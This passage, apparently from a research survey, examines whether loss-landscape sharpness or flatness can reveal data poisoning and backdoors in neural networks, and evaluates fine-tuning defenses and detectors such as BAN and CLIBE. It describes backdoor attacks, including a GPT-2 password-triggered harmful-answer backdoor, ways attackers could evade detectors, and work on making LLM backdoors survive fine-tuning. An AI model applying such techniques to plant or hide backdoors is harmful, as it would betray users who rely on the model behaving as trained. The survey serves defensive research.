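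*Position* (2025), a paper on how fragile generalization measures are, argues that researchers should routinely report how a measure responds to sample size and to the difficulty of the data. In one of its examples, changing Adam's learning rate reversed the direction in which a measure based on weight size moved as the data became more complex.

Grokking gives a stranger false alarm, because the training data stay the same. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but does well on new ones only much later. Fan and colleagues trained a network on about a third of the possible problems in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. Between 500 and 5,000 passes over the data, the training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose greatly. The basin shrank steadily throughout, even before test accuracy began to rise.

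Picking the flatter of two saved versions would therefore have selected the one that had only memorized its examples. Earlier work found that the final networks in such tasks use a simple rule based on the cyclic structure of the arithmetic. Fan and colleagues suggest that the final network is simple but not flat, which weakens the description-length argument for flat minima. Longer training on MNIST had no comparable effect on the basin, so this may be specific to such arithmetic tasks.

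Flatness can still be useful when the training data are fixed. Fan and colleagues found that smaller batches and sharpness-aware training on the same data gave both larger basins and somewhat better test accuracy. Among networks that differed only in their starting weights, the relationship between basin size and test accuracy was noisy and depended on the task.

### Do these experiments resemble real attacks?

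The researchers wanted minima that generalize badly and had little reason to imitate an attacker. Their methods require very different kinds of access.

| Experiment | What the attacker must control | Poison |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, MNIST | Training data and the weight of the attack term | 59,488 mislabeled images against 512 clean ones |
| Liu and colleagues | Starting weights | Random labels in the first phase, none in the second |
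| Huang and colleagues, SVHN | Loss function and training data | Reversed loss on images from a pool of 531,000 |
| Scherlis and Belrose | Loss function and training data | Loss rewarding errors on a separate set of images |
| Fan and colleagues | Training data | Mislabeled images, from about 3% of the training set |

Only the last resembles an ordinary availability attack, in which the attacker adds examples to someone else's training set. The others fit an attacker who supplies a pretrained network or runs the training. Such an attacker could also choose the optimizer, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this choice alone can hide the difference in sharpness.

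The content of the poison is also unrealistic. Memorizing scattered wrong labels means fitting exceptions close to correctly labeled points, which tends to make the network sharp. A competent attacker would choose examples that consistently push the network in one direction, as the dictionary attack on SpamBayes did with correctly labeled messages. In the product model with two weights, a single well-chosen example made the network flatter than the true solution. The experiments may therefore measure how much a network has memorized, which needn't match how much harm the poison does.

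Theory also suggests that a few arbitrary wrong labels make a weak attack. *Deep lifts* (2026) studies regression problems in which an attacker sees the inputs and then changes a limited number of labels by a limited amount. It bounds the error of a network drawn at random from those that fit the data, if a small network comes close to the true function. The bound applies to random draws, not gradient training, but it is consistent with researchers needing large attack sets to make networks fail badly.

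The most useful missing experiment would poison a few percent of the data with examples chosen for their effect, then compare the resulting networks with clean ones that have the same architecture, optimizer, amount of data and final training loss on clean data. It should also include an attacker who tries to keep the network flat, since nobody in these experiments tried to hide the poison.

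## Are backdoored networks sharper, and does flattening them remove the backdoor?

Studies disagree on whether backdoors make a network sharper on clean data. One research group found that backdoored image classifiers had about 30 times the curvature of a clean one. Another found that most backdoored classifiers of the same design were fairly flat. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished network a little longer on new examples, often both removes a backdoor and lowers the curvature. But some defenses remove the backdoor and leave the network sharper, and others leave it flat with the backdoor still working.

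### Two sets of measurements

Both groups trained PreAct-ResNet18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 photographs. In most of their attacks, 10% of the training images were poisoned.

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) compared a clean network with several backdoored ones in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*. All four backdoors in the table worked on every triggered test image.

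| Network | Trigger | Largest eigenvalue | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 20.1 | 95.2% |
| BadNets | Small patch, the same on every image | 573.8 | 93.0% |
| Blended | Faint picture mixed into the whole image | 715.5 | 94.1% |
| Trojan | Patch designed to excite chosen units | 616.3 | 89.6% |
| Input-aware | Different pattern for each image | 564.2 | 92.5% |

A follow-up paper by Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, adds four attacks. The backdoored networks had eigenvalues from 514 to 718, or 26 to 36 times the curvature of the clean one. The gap became clear only late in training, as accuracy and attack success leveled off. Karim and colleagues think a backdoored network ends up at a sharper minimum because it has to learn both clean and poisoned data.

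Wu and colleagues reached a different result in *BackdoorBench*. They computed the Hessian on 1,024 randomly chosen images and found that most backdoored networks were in relatively flat regions of the loss on clean data. The exception they name is the network backdoored with WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly. Its largest eigenvalue was 176.2, still only about a third of the lowest value from the other group.

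Wu and colleagues don't give an eigenvalue for a clean network, so "relatively flat" has no fixed reference point. If their clean network had an eigenvalue of 2, a backdoored one at 40 would look flat next to the numbers in the table but still be 20 times as sharp as the clean one. The two papers therefore disagree about how sharp a backdoored network is, but not necessarily about whether it is sharper than a clean one.

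### What could explain the difference?

The most important open question is which images the first group used in its measurements. Karim and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they computed the loss on the clean training set, but in 2024 they wrote that they used training images with their true labels, and their proof includes triggered images in that set. Both papers report identical eigenvalues for the four attacks in the table, so they seem to describe the same measurements.

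The difference matters because a backdoored network has a high loss on triggered images with their true labels and is far from a stationary point of that loss. After a defense removes the backdoor, the network classifies most of these images correctly again. With the 2024 defense, the share classified correctly rose from 0% to between 55% and 87%, depending on the attack. If the sample included triggered images, the eigenvalue would partly measure whether the backdoor works, and a defender without the trigger couldn't reproduce the measurement.

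The sample sizes also differed. Karim and colleagues used a single batch of 200 images, about a fifth as many as Wu and colleagues. The largest eigenvalue tends to be higher on a small sample, because the steepest direction is partly fitted to the quirks of those particular images. This could explain some of the difference between the two groups' results, but not the clean network's value of 20.1, if that measurement also used 200 images.

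The backdoored networks might also be sharper because they fit the clean images less well. All four in the table had clean test accuracy 1 to 6 percentage points below the clean network's. If they were also less confident on clean training images, that alone would increase the curvature of their cross-entropy.

Poisoning can make a network fit clean data less well. For one attack that keeps the true labels, Wu and colleagues found that the backdoored network's accuracy on the clean images they later used for fine-tuning was 99% at a 5% poisoning rate and 92% at 10%. A fair comparison of sharpness would use networks with the same clean training loss, but neither group reports that loss alongside the eigenvalues.

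Raw eigenvalues from two laboratories with different training recipes are also hard to compare because they depend on the scale of the weights, and neither group used a measure that corrects for it. PreAct-ResNet18 uses batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, so the size of many weights affects the raw curvature but hardly affects the output. Weight decay and training length both affect weight size. Karim and colleagues trained their backdoored networks for 250 passes over the data, longer than usual, to make sure the attacks worked.

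Augmentation could matter too, because a network usually has a higher loss on freshly shifted and mirrored copies of the training images than on the originals. The descriptions don't make clear which of these the two groups used, or whether they measured at comparable points in training.

None of this fully explains the gap in the first group's own comparison, a factor of about 30 that appeared with eight different attacks. But that comparison has only one figure for a clean network, and it is unclear which images were used. Wu and colleagues offer their trained networks for download, so someone could measure both groups' networks on the same images.

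### Does theory predict a sharper minimum?

Karim and colleagues back up their measurements with a theorem. It uses two limits on curvature:

- L_c is the highest rate at which the loss gradient for a clean image can change as the weights move.
- L_b is the same limit for a triggered image with its true label.

The theorem states that the average loss over clean and poisoned images has a curvature of at most L_b, which is larger than L_c, the limit for a network trained only on clean images. Karim and colleagues take this as support for the claim that backdoored networks reach sharper minima.

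But a higher limit doesn't imply higher curvature at the minimum. For example, a loss with one weight and a curvature of 4 everywhere has a limit of 4. Another one-weight loss has a curvature of 1 within a distance of 1 from its minimum and 10 farther out. Its limit is 10, but its minimum is four times flatter than the first loss's.

A more basic problem is that the limits apply to all possible weights, so they describe a loss function rather than a particular trained network. Whether or not a network is backdoored, its limit is L_b when we measure it on the mixture of clean and triggered images, and L_c when we measure it on clean images alone. We therefore can't use the theorem to tell whether a clean or a backdoored network is sharper on the same images.

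The argument that L_b exceeds L_c is also informal. It starts from a backdoored network and moves the weights slightly, until the trigger stops working. A few weights are very sensitive to the trigger, so the gradient for triggered images should change a lot over this short distance, while the gradient for clean images changes little. This is plausible near a working backdoor, but L_b and L_c are each a maximum over all pairs of weight settings, and a comparison at one pair doesn't determine which maximum is larger.

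The theorem therefore doesn't settle the question, which has to be answered by experiment. This agrees with the two-weight model described earlier, in which a poisoned solution could be flatter than the true one, sharper than it, or equally sharp.

### Fine-tuning on clean images

Measuring the same network before and after a defense gives stronger evidence of a link between sharpness and backdoors. In 2023, Karim and colleagues fine-tuned their four backdoored networks on roughly 500 clean images, about 1% of the size of the training set. They tried changing all the weights, all but the last layer's, and only the last layer's. The table gives ranges over the four attacks.

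| Weights changed | Largest eigenvalue | Attack success rate | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 564–716 | 100% | 89.6–94.1% |
| All, with SGD | 2.3–4.7 | 3.8–4.9% | 82.2–88.6% |
| All but the last layer, with SGD | 2.5–5.1 | 4.0–5.1% | 81.9–87.5% |
| Last layer, with SGD | 447–613 | 93.6–98.3% | 87.4–93.5% |
| Last layer, with natural gradient | 1.2–2.8 | 0.4–2.6% | 84.2–91.2% |

In every row, the eigenvalue and the attack success rate either both fell or both stayed high. Fine-tuning the whole network with SGD lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 7 points. The same fine-tuning lowered a clean network's accuracy by about 3 points, so some of the loss comes from training on so few images, not from the backdoor.

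The last row shows the defense that Karim and colleagues propose, which uses natural gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent steps in the direction that lowers the loss most for a given change in the weights, while natural gradient descent steps in the direction that lowers it most for a given change in the output probabilities. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which lengthens the step in directions where the outputs respond weakly. Inverting that matrix for a whole network would take far too much computation, but it is feasible for the last layer, which has only 5,120 weights. The defense also penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for clean images.

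Changing the last layer alone flattened the whole network, as measured by the eigenvalue that Karim and colleagues computed over all the weights. This could have happened in two simple ways. Smaller weights in the last layer would make the scores less sensitive to every earlier layer, which changes how strongly the network responds to its features. Larger scores for the correct classes would reduce the curvature of cross-entropy, but this may only make the network more confident. The published numbers don't show which occurred.

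The repaired networks were also flatter than the clean one. For the Trojan attack, the eigenvalue fell to 2.7, compared with 20.1 for the clean network, but clean accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 95.2%. Fine-tuning therefore did not return the network to the state it would have reached without poison. In the earlier experiments on digits, networks that learned from less data had larger basins, so the repaired network may look flat because it has forgotten part of what it learned from 50,000 images.

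### The same treatment, with different results

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, also fine-tuned backdoored PreAct-ResNet18 networks on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They used the same learning rate (0.01) and number of passes (100) as Karim and colleagues, but got very different results from ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network.

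| Attack | Attack success afterwards, Karim and colleagues | Accuracy lost, Karim and colleagues | Attack success afterwards, Zhu and colleagues | Accuracy lost, Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 4.9% | 7.0 points | 6.1% | 2.6 points |
| Blended | 4.8% | 6.5 points | 88.0% | 1.4 points |
| Trojan | 3.8% | 7.4 points | 99.7% | 0.9 points |
| Input-aware | 4.7% | 3.9 points | 69.5% | 1.8 points |

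Three of the four backdoors tested by Zhu and colleagues survived fine-tuning, and the networks lost little accuracy, which suggests that fine-tuning hardly changed the networks. The other group's networks lost both the backdoor and several points of accuracy.

The difference in sharpness might explain this. At a learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient descent can stay at a minimum only if the largest eigenvalue is below 200. Standard momentum of 0.9 would raise the limit to 380. The eigenvalues of 564 to 716 exceed both limits, so fine-tuning at this rate would push those networks out of their minima and into flatter regions. Zhu and colleagues used the attack settings of *BackdoorBench*, where most networks were fairly flat and even the sharp exception, at 176, was below the limit, so their networks could stay at their minima.

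This would also explain why SGD on the last layer alone did so little. When only those weights can move, only the curvature along them matters, and that curvature may be well below the limit even if the whole network's isn't.

The explanation is a conjecture, and the limit is exact only for full-batch training on the data used to measure the curvature. If the explanation is right, it changes how to interpret the first group's results. The original network's sharpness would have made ordinary fine-tuning effective, and the low curvature afterwards would be a by-product of leaving a region too sharp for training to stay in.

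### Is flatness the cause?

A successful defense has to change the weights that carry the backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning may not do this, because a network that already fits the clean images has almost no gradient on them. In the attack mentioned above, Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely changed the activity of the network's units when 5% of the data was poisoned. At 10%, the network fit the clean images less well, and fine-tuning both changed that activity and weakened the backdoor much more.

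FT-SAM, a defense proposed by Zhu and colleagues, fine-tunes the network with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). SAM moves the weights uphill in loss and computes the gradient there. This gradient is much larger than the one at the original weights, so fine-tuning changes the network even though it already fits the data. FT-SAM also scales the uphill move to the size of each weight, as adaptive sharpness does. In the last convolutional layer, the units that responded most to the trigger tended to have the largest weights, and FT-SAM changed those units most.

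Zhu and colleagues tested FT-SAM on ten attacks, with 5% of the training images for fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered average attack success from 95.7% to 38.8%, while FT-SAM lowered it to 2.5%. Average clean accuracy rose from 91.2% to 92.1%, mostly because of two attacks that had damaged it. With only 1% of the images, FT-SAM still reduced the Blended attack's success rate to 3.0%, but clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points.

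FT-SAM uses an algorithm designed to find flat minima, but Zhu and colleagues did not measure curvature. They argue that it works by shrinking the large weights in trigger-sensitive units. Their data are also consistent with an explanation based on flatness, but don't require one.

Karim and colleagues also compared SAM with SGD. When they fine-tuned all the layers, average attack success over seven attacks was 5.9% with SAM and 7.0% with SGD. When they fine-tuned only the last layer with SAM, attack success was still between 82% and 92%. So optimizing for flatness isn't enough if the right weights are frozen. Running SGD on the last layer for 2,500 passes instead of 100 reduced attack success to 7% for Blended but left it at 82% for BadNets.

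The 2024 defense by Karim and colleagues aims at flatness directly. It minimizes

clean loss + a · trace(F) + ½b · Σ F̄ᵢᵢ(wᵢ − w̄ᵢ)²,

where F is the Fisher matrix on clean images, w̄ are the weights of the backdoored network, F̄ is the Fisher matrix at those weights, and a and b are constants. The middle term stands in for the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which would take too long to compute at every step. The last term protects the weights that matter most for clean images. A faster version breaks each layer's weight matrix into singular vectors and singular values, which give the directions and strengths of its effects, and adjusts only the strengths. For one layer used as an example, this reduces the number of adjustable quantities from 819,200 to 256.

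Testing the defense without its middle term gives some idea of how much the emphasis on flatness adds. Averaged over eight attacks, attack success was 99.7% before the defense, 4.6% after the defense without the term, and 1.5% after the full defense. Most of the removal therefore happened without any explicit push toward flatness. Including the term lowered attack success further but slightly reduced clean accuracy.

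This still doesn't isolate flatness as the cause. Karim and colleagues don't report the curvature of the version without the term, and ordinary fine-tuning had flattened their networks too. They define trace(F) as the average squared length of the loss gradient for individual clean images. A network can lower it by becoming more confident in answers that are already correct, which needn't affect the backdoor.

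### Removal without flatness, and flatness without removal

If flattening were what removes backdoors, every successful defense should leave a flatter network. Wu and colleagues checked four defenses against the BadNets and Blended attacks and found that the loss generally became sharper, on both clean and poisoned images. This was clearest for two of the defenses:

- Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) trains on the poisoned set, picks out images whose loss falls unusually fast, and then trains the network to unlearn them.
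- Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) switches off units that are especially sensitive to small changes in their weights.

The clean loss was flat after the other two methods, Neural Cleanse (NC) and neural attention distillation (NAD). NC reconstructs a likely trigger and retrains the network to ignore it. NAD fine-tunes the network using a second, already fine-tuned copy as its teacher.

Zhu and colleagues report how well the same four defenses worked against these attacks, using the same network, data and poisoning rate. The table combines the two papers' results.

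| Defense | Clean loss afterwards | Attack success, BadNets | Attack success, Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Relatively flat | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| ABL | Sharper | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| ANP | Sharper | 3.8% | 57.4% |
| NC | Flat | 0.9% | 84.3% |
| NAD | Flat | 2.0% | 55.0% |

ABL removed both backdoors almost completely and left a sharper network. NC left a flat network in which the Blended backdoor still worked 84% of the time. Both results are evidence against equating flatness with backdoor removal. However, the curvature and the success rates may come from separate training runs. ABL also reduced clean accuracy to 80% and 74%, so part of the added sharpness could come from a worse fit to the clean images.

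One result in the 2024 paper by Karim and colleagues seems to contradict this, since it gives eigenvalues of only 8 to 11 for four attacks after ANP. But it is weak evidence about ANP, because the table's caption describes that row as ordinary fine-tuning, and two of the row's four accuracies are identical to those for ordinary fine-tuning in the 2023 paper. The 2024 paper also repeats the clean-network accuracies that the 2023 paper lists for ordinary fine-tuning, ANP and two other defenses, in the same order but under four different headings.

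For the same reason, the 2024 paper adds little independent support for the link between flatness and backdoor removal. For the four attacks in both papers, its new defense has exactly the same eigenvalues, traces and attack success rates as the 2023 natural-gradient defense, although the two methods work differently.

Experiments on training with SAM agree with the *BackdoorBench* results. SAM strengthened a network's response to the trigger when the training set contained poison, but FT-SAM, which uses nearly the same algorithm on clean images, removes the backdoor. The training data seems to matter more than whether the training method optimizes for flatness. An attacker can also deliberately produce low curvature, so a flat network isn't necessarily clean.

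### The backdoor's own basin

The curvature of the triggered loss may be more informative than the sharpness of the clean loss about whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning.

*Broadening the Backdoor Basin* (2026) studies this in large language models, where many backdoors disappear once users fine-tune the model on clean tasks. The researchers changed the weights by controlled amounts and measured the effect on the backdoor. With conventional poisoning, the backdoor usually sat in a narrow, sharp basin of the loss on triggered inputs. The small weight changes from ordinary fine-tuning were enough to push the model out of this basin, and the attack success rate fell quickly.

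The same change in weights can remove a backdoor or leave it nearly intact, depending on how sharply the triggered loss curves. Suppose the triggered loss is near zero and fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.3 along some direction. If the curvature in that direction is 100, the loss rises by ½ × 100 × 0.3² = 4.5, and the probability of a one-word malicious answer falls from nearly 100% to about 1%. If the curvature is 1, the loss rises by only 0.045 and the probability stays near 96%. The clean loss could be equally flat in both cases.

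The finding helps explain why fine-tuning works on many language models, but a defender can't use it to recognize a backdoored model, because measuring this basin requires the trigger. It is consistent with the flat clean losses in *BackdoorBench* because it concerns a different loss.

If the same explanation held for image classifiers, ordinary fine-tuning should remove backdoors with a sharp triggered loss and fail to remove those with a flat one. Wu and colleagues found both kinds: the triggered loss was usually sharp for triggers that differ from image to image, but even flatter than the clean loss for several triggers that are the same on every image. BadNets was an exception, with a sharp triggered loss despite its fixed patch. Wu and colleagues suggest that its trigger strongly excites one path through the network.

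The next table compares these findings with Zhu and colleagues' results from ordinary fine-tuning on 5% of the training images. SSBA adds a faint pattern specific to each image, SIG adds faint stripes, and LF adds a smooth, low-frequency pattern.

| Attack | Triggered loss | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Sharp | 93.8% | 1.7% |
| WaNet | Sharp | 98.9% | 1.3% |
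| Input-aware | Sharp | 98.4% | 65.9% |
| SSBA | Sharp | 97.1% | 90.0% |
| SIG | Flat | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| Trojan | Flat | 100.0% | 35.5% |
| LF | Flat | 99.1% | 93.9% |

The prediction fits BadNets, WaNet and LF but clearly fails for SSBA and SIG. This is a rough check, because it covers only seven attacks and classifies curvature only as sharp or flat. Still, the sharpness of the triggered loss doesn't seem to determine which backdoors survive in these classifiers.

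One reason may be that the largest eigenvalue describes only the direction of steepest curvature, and that curvature has no effect if fine-tuning doesn't move the weights in that direction. The SSBA backdoor could therefore sit in a sharp basin and still survive if fine-tuning on clean images moves the weights along flat directions.

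## What would a usable test for poisoning need?

A usable test would have to find poisoned networks that a simple accuracy check misses, while raising very few false alarms. No published measurement of plain sharpness meets that standard. The most successful tests change a network's weights and look at which answers it then gives. If poisoned networks are rare, most of the alarms from even these tests could be false.

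### Checking accuracy on fresh examples

The simplest alternative to a curvature test is to count the network's mistakes on labeled, untampered examples that it hasn't trained on. By Hoeffding's inequality, if n examples are drawn at random, the probability that the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²). Setting this bound to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)), which is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 13.6 for 100.

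That is precise enough to expose severe availability poisoning without measuring curvature. Even 100 examples would distinguish the normal house-number networks of Huang and colleagues from the poisoned ones. The inequality allows for the worst case, so the real margin can be smaller. With 1,000 examples, it is about one point for a network that is right 97% of the time.

Small drops in accuracy are harder to detect, because measuring accuracy to within one percentage point takes about 18,400 examples by Hoeffding's inequality. The defender must also know what accuracy an untampered network would have reached. A backdoor may cause a drop too small to notice. The BadNets traffic-sign detector lost 0.7 points on clean images, which a change in the training recipe could also explain.

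Curvature is therefore worth measuring when labels are missing or when the harm appears only with a trigger. The trigger case matters more, because a defender without labels can often pay for a few hundred.

### Curvature with respect to the input

Every measure so far describes how the loss changes as the weights move. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) keep the weights fixed and move the input instead. A trigger is a change to the input, often a small one, that changes the loss a lot. The loss of a backdoored network should therefore curve steeply in the trigger's direction, even at a clean input.

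In the earlier two-weight linear model, the Hessian with respect to the weights on clean data was the same for the true weights (1, 0) and the backdoored weights (1, 5). The Hessian with respect to the input, however, is ββᵀ, where β is the weight vector. Its largest eigenvalue is 1 for the true weights and 26 for the backdoored ones, and for the backdoored weights the direction of greatest curvature is almost entirely along the trigger.

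For a deeper network, Granziol and Flynn estimate how large the new eigenvalue should be. If the slope at the clean input is close to zero and the trigger lies along a single eigenvector, the eigenvalue is about

2 × (rise in loss) / (squared length of the trigger).

An attacker can weaken the signal by using a larger trigger. Suppose the trigger lowers the probability of the correct class from nearly 1 to 0.001, which raises the loss by 6.9. If it changes four pixels by 1, its squared length is 4 and the eigenvalue is about 3.5. If it is a faint picture that changes all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit by 0.2, its squared length is 31 and the eigenvalue is only 0.44. In the linear model, a trigger of 100 with a weight of 0.05 has the same effect on the output as before, but the largest eigenvalue is 1.0025, almost the same as for the true weights.

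Granziol and Flynn tested the idea on softmax regression, a one-layer classifier, trained on MNIST digits. They put a tiny cross in the corner of 10% of the images that weren't zeros and relabeled those images as zeros. Test accuracy was 87.75%, compared with 88.24% without poison, and adding the cross made the poisoned classifier predict zero for about 80% of the images that both classifiers otherwise got right. The largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian rose only slightly, while that of the input Hessian rose much more. The cross was plainly visible in the input Hessian's top eigenvector, and subtracting that eigenvector's component from each image stopped most of the attack with little loss of accuracy.

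The signal was weaker in larger networks. In a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the extra eigenvalue became indistinguishable from the others as the share of poisoned images fell, well before the backdoor stopped working. This is a serious weakness because an attack can succeed with very little poison. At a learning rate of 0.03, poisoning 0.1% of the images, or about 50, gave an attack success rate of 77%. The eigenvector also showed the trigger less precisely on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and less precisely still on ImageNet.

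They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to answer harmful questions when the prompt contained the password "masterofthemanor". They ranked every token (word piece) in the vocabulary by its weight in the top eigenvector of the input Hessian. The pieces of the password ranked between 30,000 and 49,000 in the clean model and between 57 and 97 in the poisoned one. A defender who didn't know the password could search for it in the top hundred tokens, though the highest-ranked token had about 40 times the weight of any piece of the password.

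These studies compare a few networks, so they give no detection rate. Granziol and Flynn also prove their results only for linear regression and study only triggers that add the same pattern to every input. Triggers that warp the image or vary between images may leave no single steep direction.

### Noise that activates a backdoor

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for the most damaging small change to a network's units. They multiply each unit's incoming weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, with δ and ξ between −ε and ε, and choose the values that raise the clean loss most. This is a form of worst-case sharpness with two adjustable numbers per unit. A ResNet-18 has about 4,810 units but 11 million weights, so the search is much smaller than one over individual weights. As with adaptive sharpness, rescaling a single unit by a positive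 factor doesn't affect the result.

This search can exploit a backdoor. The units that respond to the trigger barely activate on clean images, but enlarging their weights and biases can activate them without the trigger. Small changes also compound. A signal that passes through ten units in a row, each amplifying it by 20%, ends up about six times as strong.

Wu and Wang compared three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one clean and two backdoored. For every ε, the backdoored networks made more mistakes than the clean one, and in most of those mistakes they predicted the attacker's chosen class. The clean network also failed under enough noise, and some of its mistakes favored one class too, though less strongly. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's class must therefore judge how concentrated the mistakes are in one class, and three networks are too few to set a cutoff.

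Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, developed this into a detector and tested it on 360 networks. It needs clean images equal to 1% of the training set, and works as follows:

1. Find the unit noise that raises the clean loss most.
2. Learn a mask that divides the features entering the last layer into those needed for correct answers and the rest.
3. Run clean images through the noisy network using only the rest.
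4. Flag the network if the answers pile up in one class.

The mask is necessary because results from the noise alone varied a lot between searches. On CIFAR-10, with three architectures and five attacks, BAN flagged 290 of 300 backdoored networks and none of 60 clean ones. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger for each class, flagged 158 of the same 300. It missed every network whose trigger differed from image to image, while BAN missed only one of them.

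Xu and colleagues also report that BAN detects two attacks designed to evade detection by making triggered and clean images look alike inside the network. But neither attack was designed against unit noise. An attacker who knew about BAN could add the same noise during training and penalize the network whenever its predictions concentrated in one class.

BAN's success doesn't mean the largest eigenvalue would work as well, since *BackdoorBench* found most backdoored networks fairly flat by that measure. BAN uses changes of a definite size rather than curvature at a point, and it considers which wrong answers appear as well as how many.

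### Backdoored networks that look flatter

In a related test on text classifiers, the backdoored networks are flatter than the clean ones. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors whose trigger is a writing style, a sentence structure or the typical phrasing of machine-written text. Methods that search for trigger words often miss these backdoors because no fixed word sets them off.

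CLIBE takes a pair of classes, such as "toxic" and "not toxic", and looks for a small change to one attention layer that makes the network classify up to 80 toxic texts as not toxic. It then checks whether the same change works on other toxic texts. In a backdoored network it usually does, because the change has activated the backdoor. In a clean network, the change tends to work only on the texts used to find it. CLIBE uses entropy to measure how tightly the resulting scores cluster, repeats the procedure for every pair of classes, and flags the network if the lowest entropy is below 2.0. In one example, the entropy was 1.11 for a backdoored network and 2.89 for a clean one.

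Zeng and colleagues made these changes to ten clean and ten backdoored networks, then computed the sum of the squared Hessian eigenvalues. The sum was significantly smaller for the backdoored networks. This is compatible with the unit-noise results because the measurements cover different weights. Wu and Wang start from the trained weights and find that the clean loss rises sooner in a backdoored network. Zeng and colleagues measure curvature at the changed weights, where the network already gives the attacker's answer to ordinary text. A backdoored network may have a wide region of such weights close to its trained weights.

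They also prove a version of this for a simplified two-layer network and normally distributed data. If the classes are far enough apart and the trigger is weak and perpendicular to the difference between them, some small change to the backdoored network's weights makes it assign most inputs to the target class, while no change of the same relative size does this to the clean network.

CLIBE flagged about 94% of 960 backdoored BERT and RoBERTa classifiers and about 3% of 960 clean ones. The false alarm rate ranged from 0 to 10% depending on the task. The method did less well on backdoors that respond to the trigger only in texts from one class. It caught 96% of these when the trigger was a writing style, 75% when it was machine-like phrasing and 58% when it was sentence structure. Zeng and colleagues also tried three attacks designed to evade CLIBE, one aimed at the entropy score and two at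 the search for weight changes, and report that none was effective.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, studies models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Its measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Let V(c) be the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss is at most c above its value at the minimum. As c shrinks toward zero, V(c) shrinks roughly in proportion to c^λ.

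For one weight with loss w², the region has a width of 2√c, so λ is 1/2. For w⁴, the width is 2c^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. For w⁶, λ is 1/6. The second derivative at the minimum is zero for both w⁴ and w⁶, so their Hessians are identical there even though their λ values differ. With n weights and positive curvature in every direction, λ is n/2, and flatter directions lower it.

Rescaling the layers doesn't change λ. On the curve w₁w₂ = 1, λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), because the loss is constant along the curve and quadratic across it at every point. But like every other measurement of the clean loss, λ can't detect a trigger that is absent from the clean data.

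Scherlis and Belrose measured a poisoned ConvNeXt's local volume, the size of such a region at one chosen cutoff. The learning coefficient λ describes how fast that size changes with the cutoff. They found that for small cutoffs, local volume changed about as fast as it would if λ were n/2, its upper limit. They suspect that this comes from using KL divergence instead of the loss, or from weighting the region by the distribution of starting weights. Either way, the poisoned network's smaller volume doesn't show that its λ was different, and they didn't estimate λ itself. Estimating it usually means sampling weights near the minimum by running noisy training for many passes over the data.

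Tests of the coefficient on poisoned networks seem rare. *Interpreting Complexity* uses a score derived from singular learning theory to flag trojan inputs that a language model has memorized. The score could help someone who has the suspicious inputs, such as a defender checking a training set, but it doesn't reveal whether a model is poisoned when the trigger is unknown.

### What changes in large language models

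*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) added random noise to the weights of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and measured their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. The scores stayed the same up to a certain amount of noise, beyond which the models quickly lost their abilities. This flat region was wider in larger models and grew during training. For Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests, the paper established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions cause no loss of safety at a noise level of 0.01 per weight.

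In the worst direction found, the same models lost every ability after a very short move. Much of this contrast comes from the large number of weights. Noise of 0.01 on each of 7 billion weights moves the model a total distance of about 840, but typically only about 0.01 along any one direction chosen in advance. A worst-case search can move the model the full 840 along the most harmful direction.

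Neither random nor worst-case noise seems promising for detecting a backdoor. Random noise hardly moves the weights in the few directions that matter to a particular trigger, so a poisoned model should look as flat as a clean one. Worst-case noise ruins every model almost immediately, which leaves little room for poisoned and clean models to differ. Searching for a specific change in behavior, as CLIBE does, seems more useful. Zeng and colleagues extended CLIBE to a text generator, a version of GPT-Neo-1.3B altered to produce toxic text, but that model is small by current standards.

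The level regions also depend on how one scores the answers. Chen and colleagues counted each answer as right or wrong, so a model's confidence could drop without lowering its score. With likelihood-based scores, the landscape was smooth and had no sharp edge. They argue that the level regions aren't just an effect of the scoring, because noise often changed an answer's wording without making it wrong. But averaging right and wrong answers can hide changes in confidence that a curvature test would use.

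A wide level region gives only a weak guarantee. Let p be a model's average score, between 0 and 1, under noise of size σ. After the weights move a distance D in any direction, the average score under the same noise is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests, Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9. With these values, the guaranteed score drops below one half once D reaches 0.004, while the noise moves the weights a distance of about 250. The guarantee also covers only the prompts in the test, which contain no trigger.

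### Must the defender know what the backdoor does?

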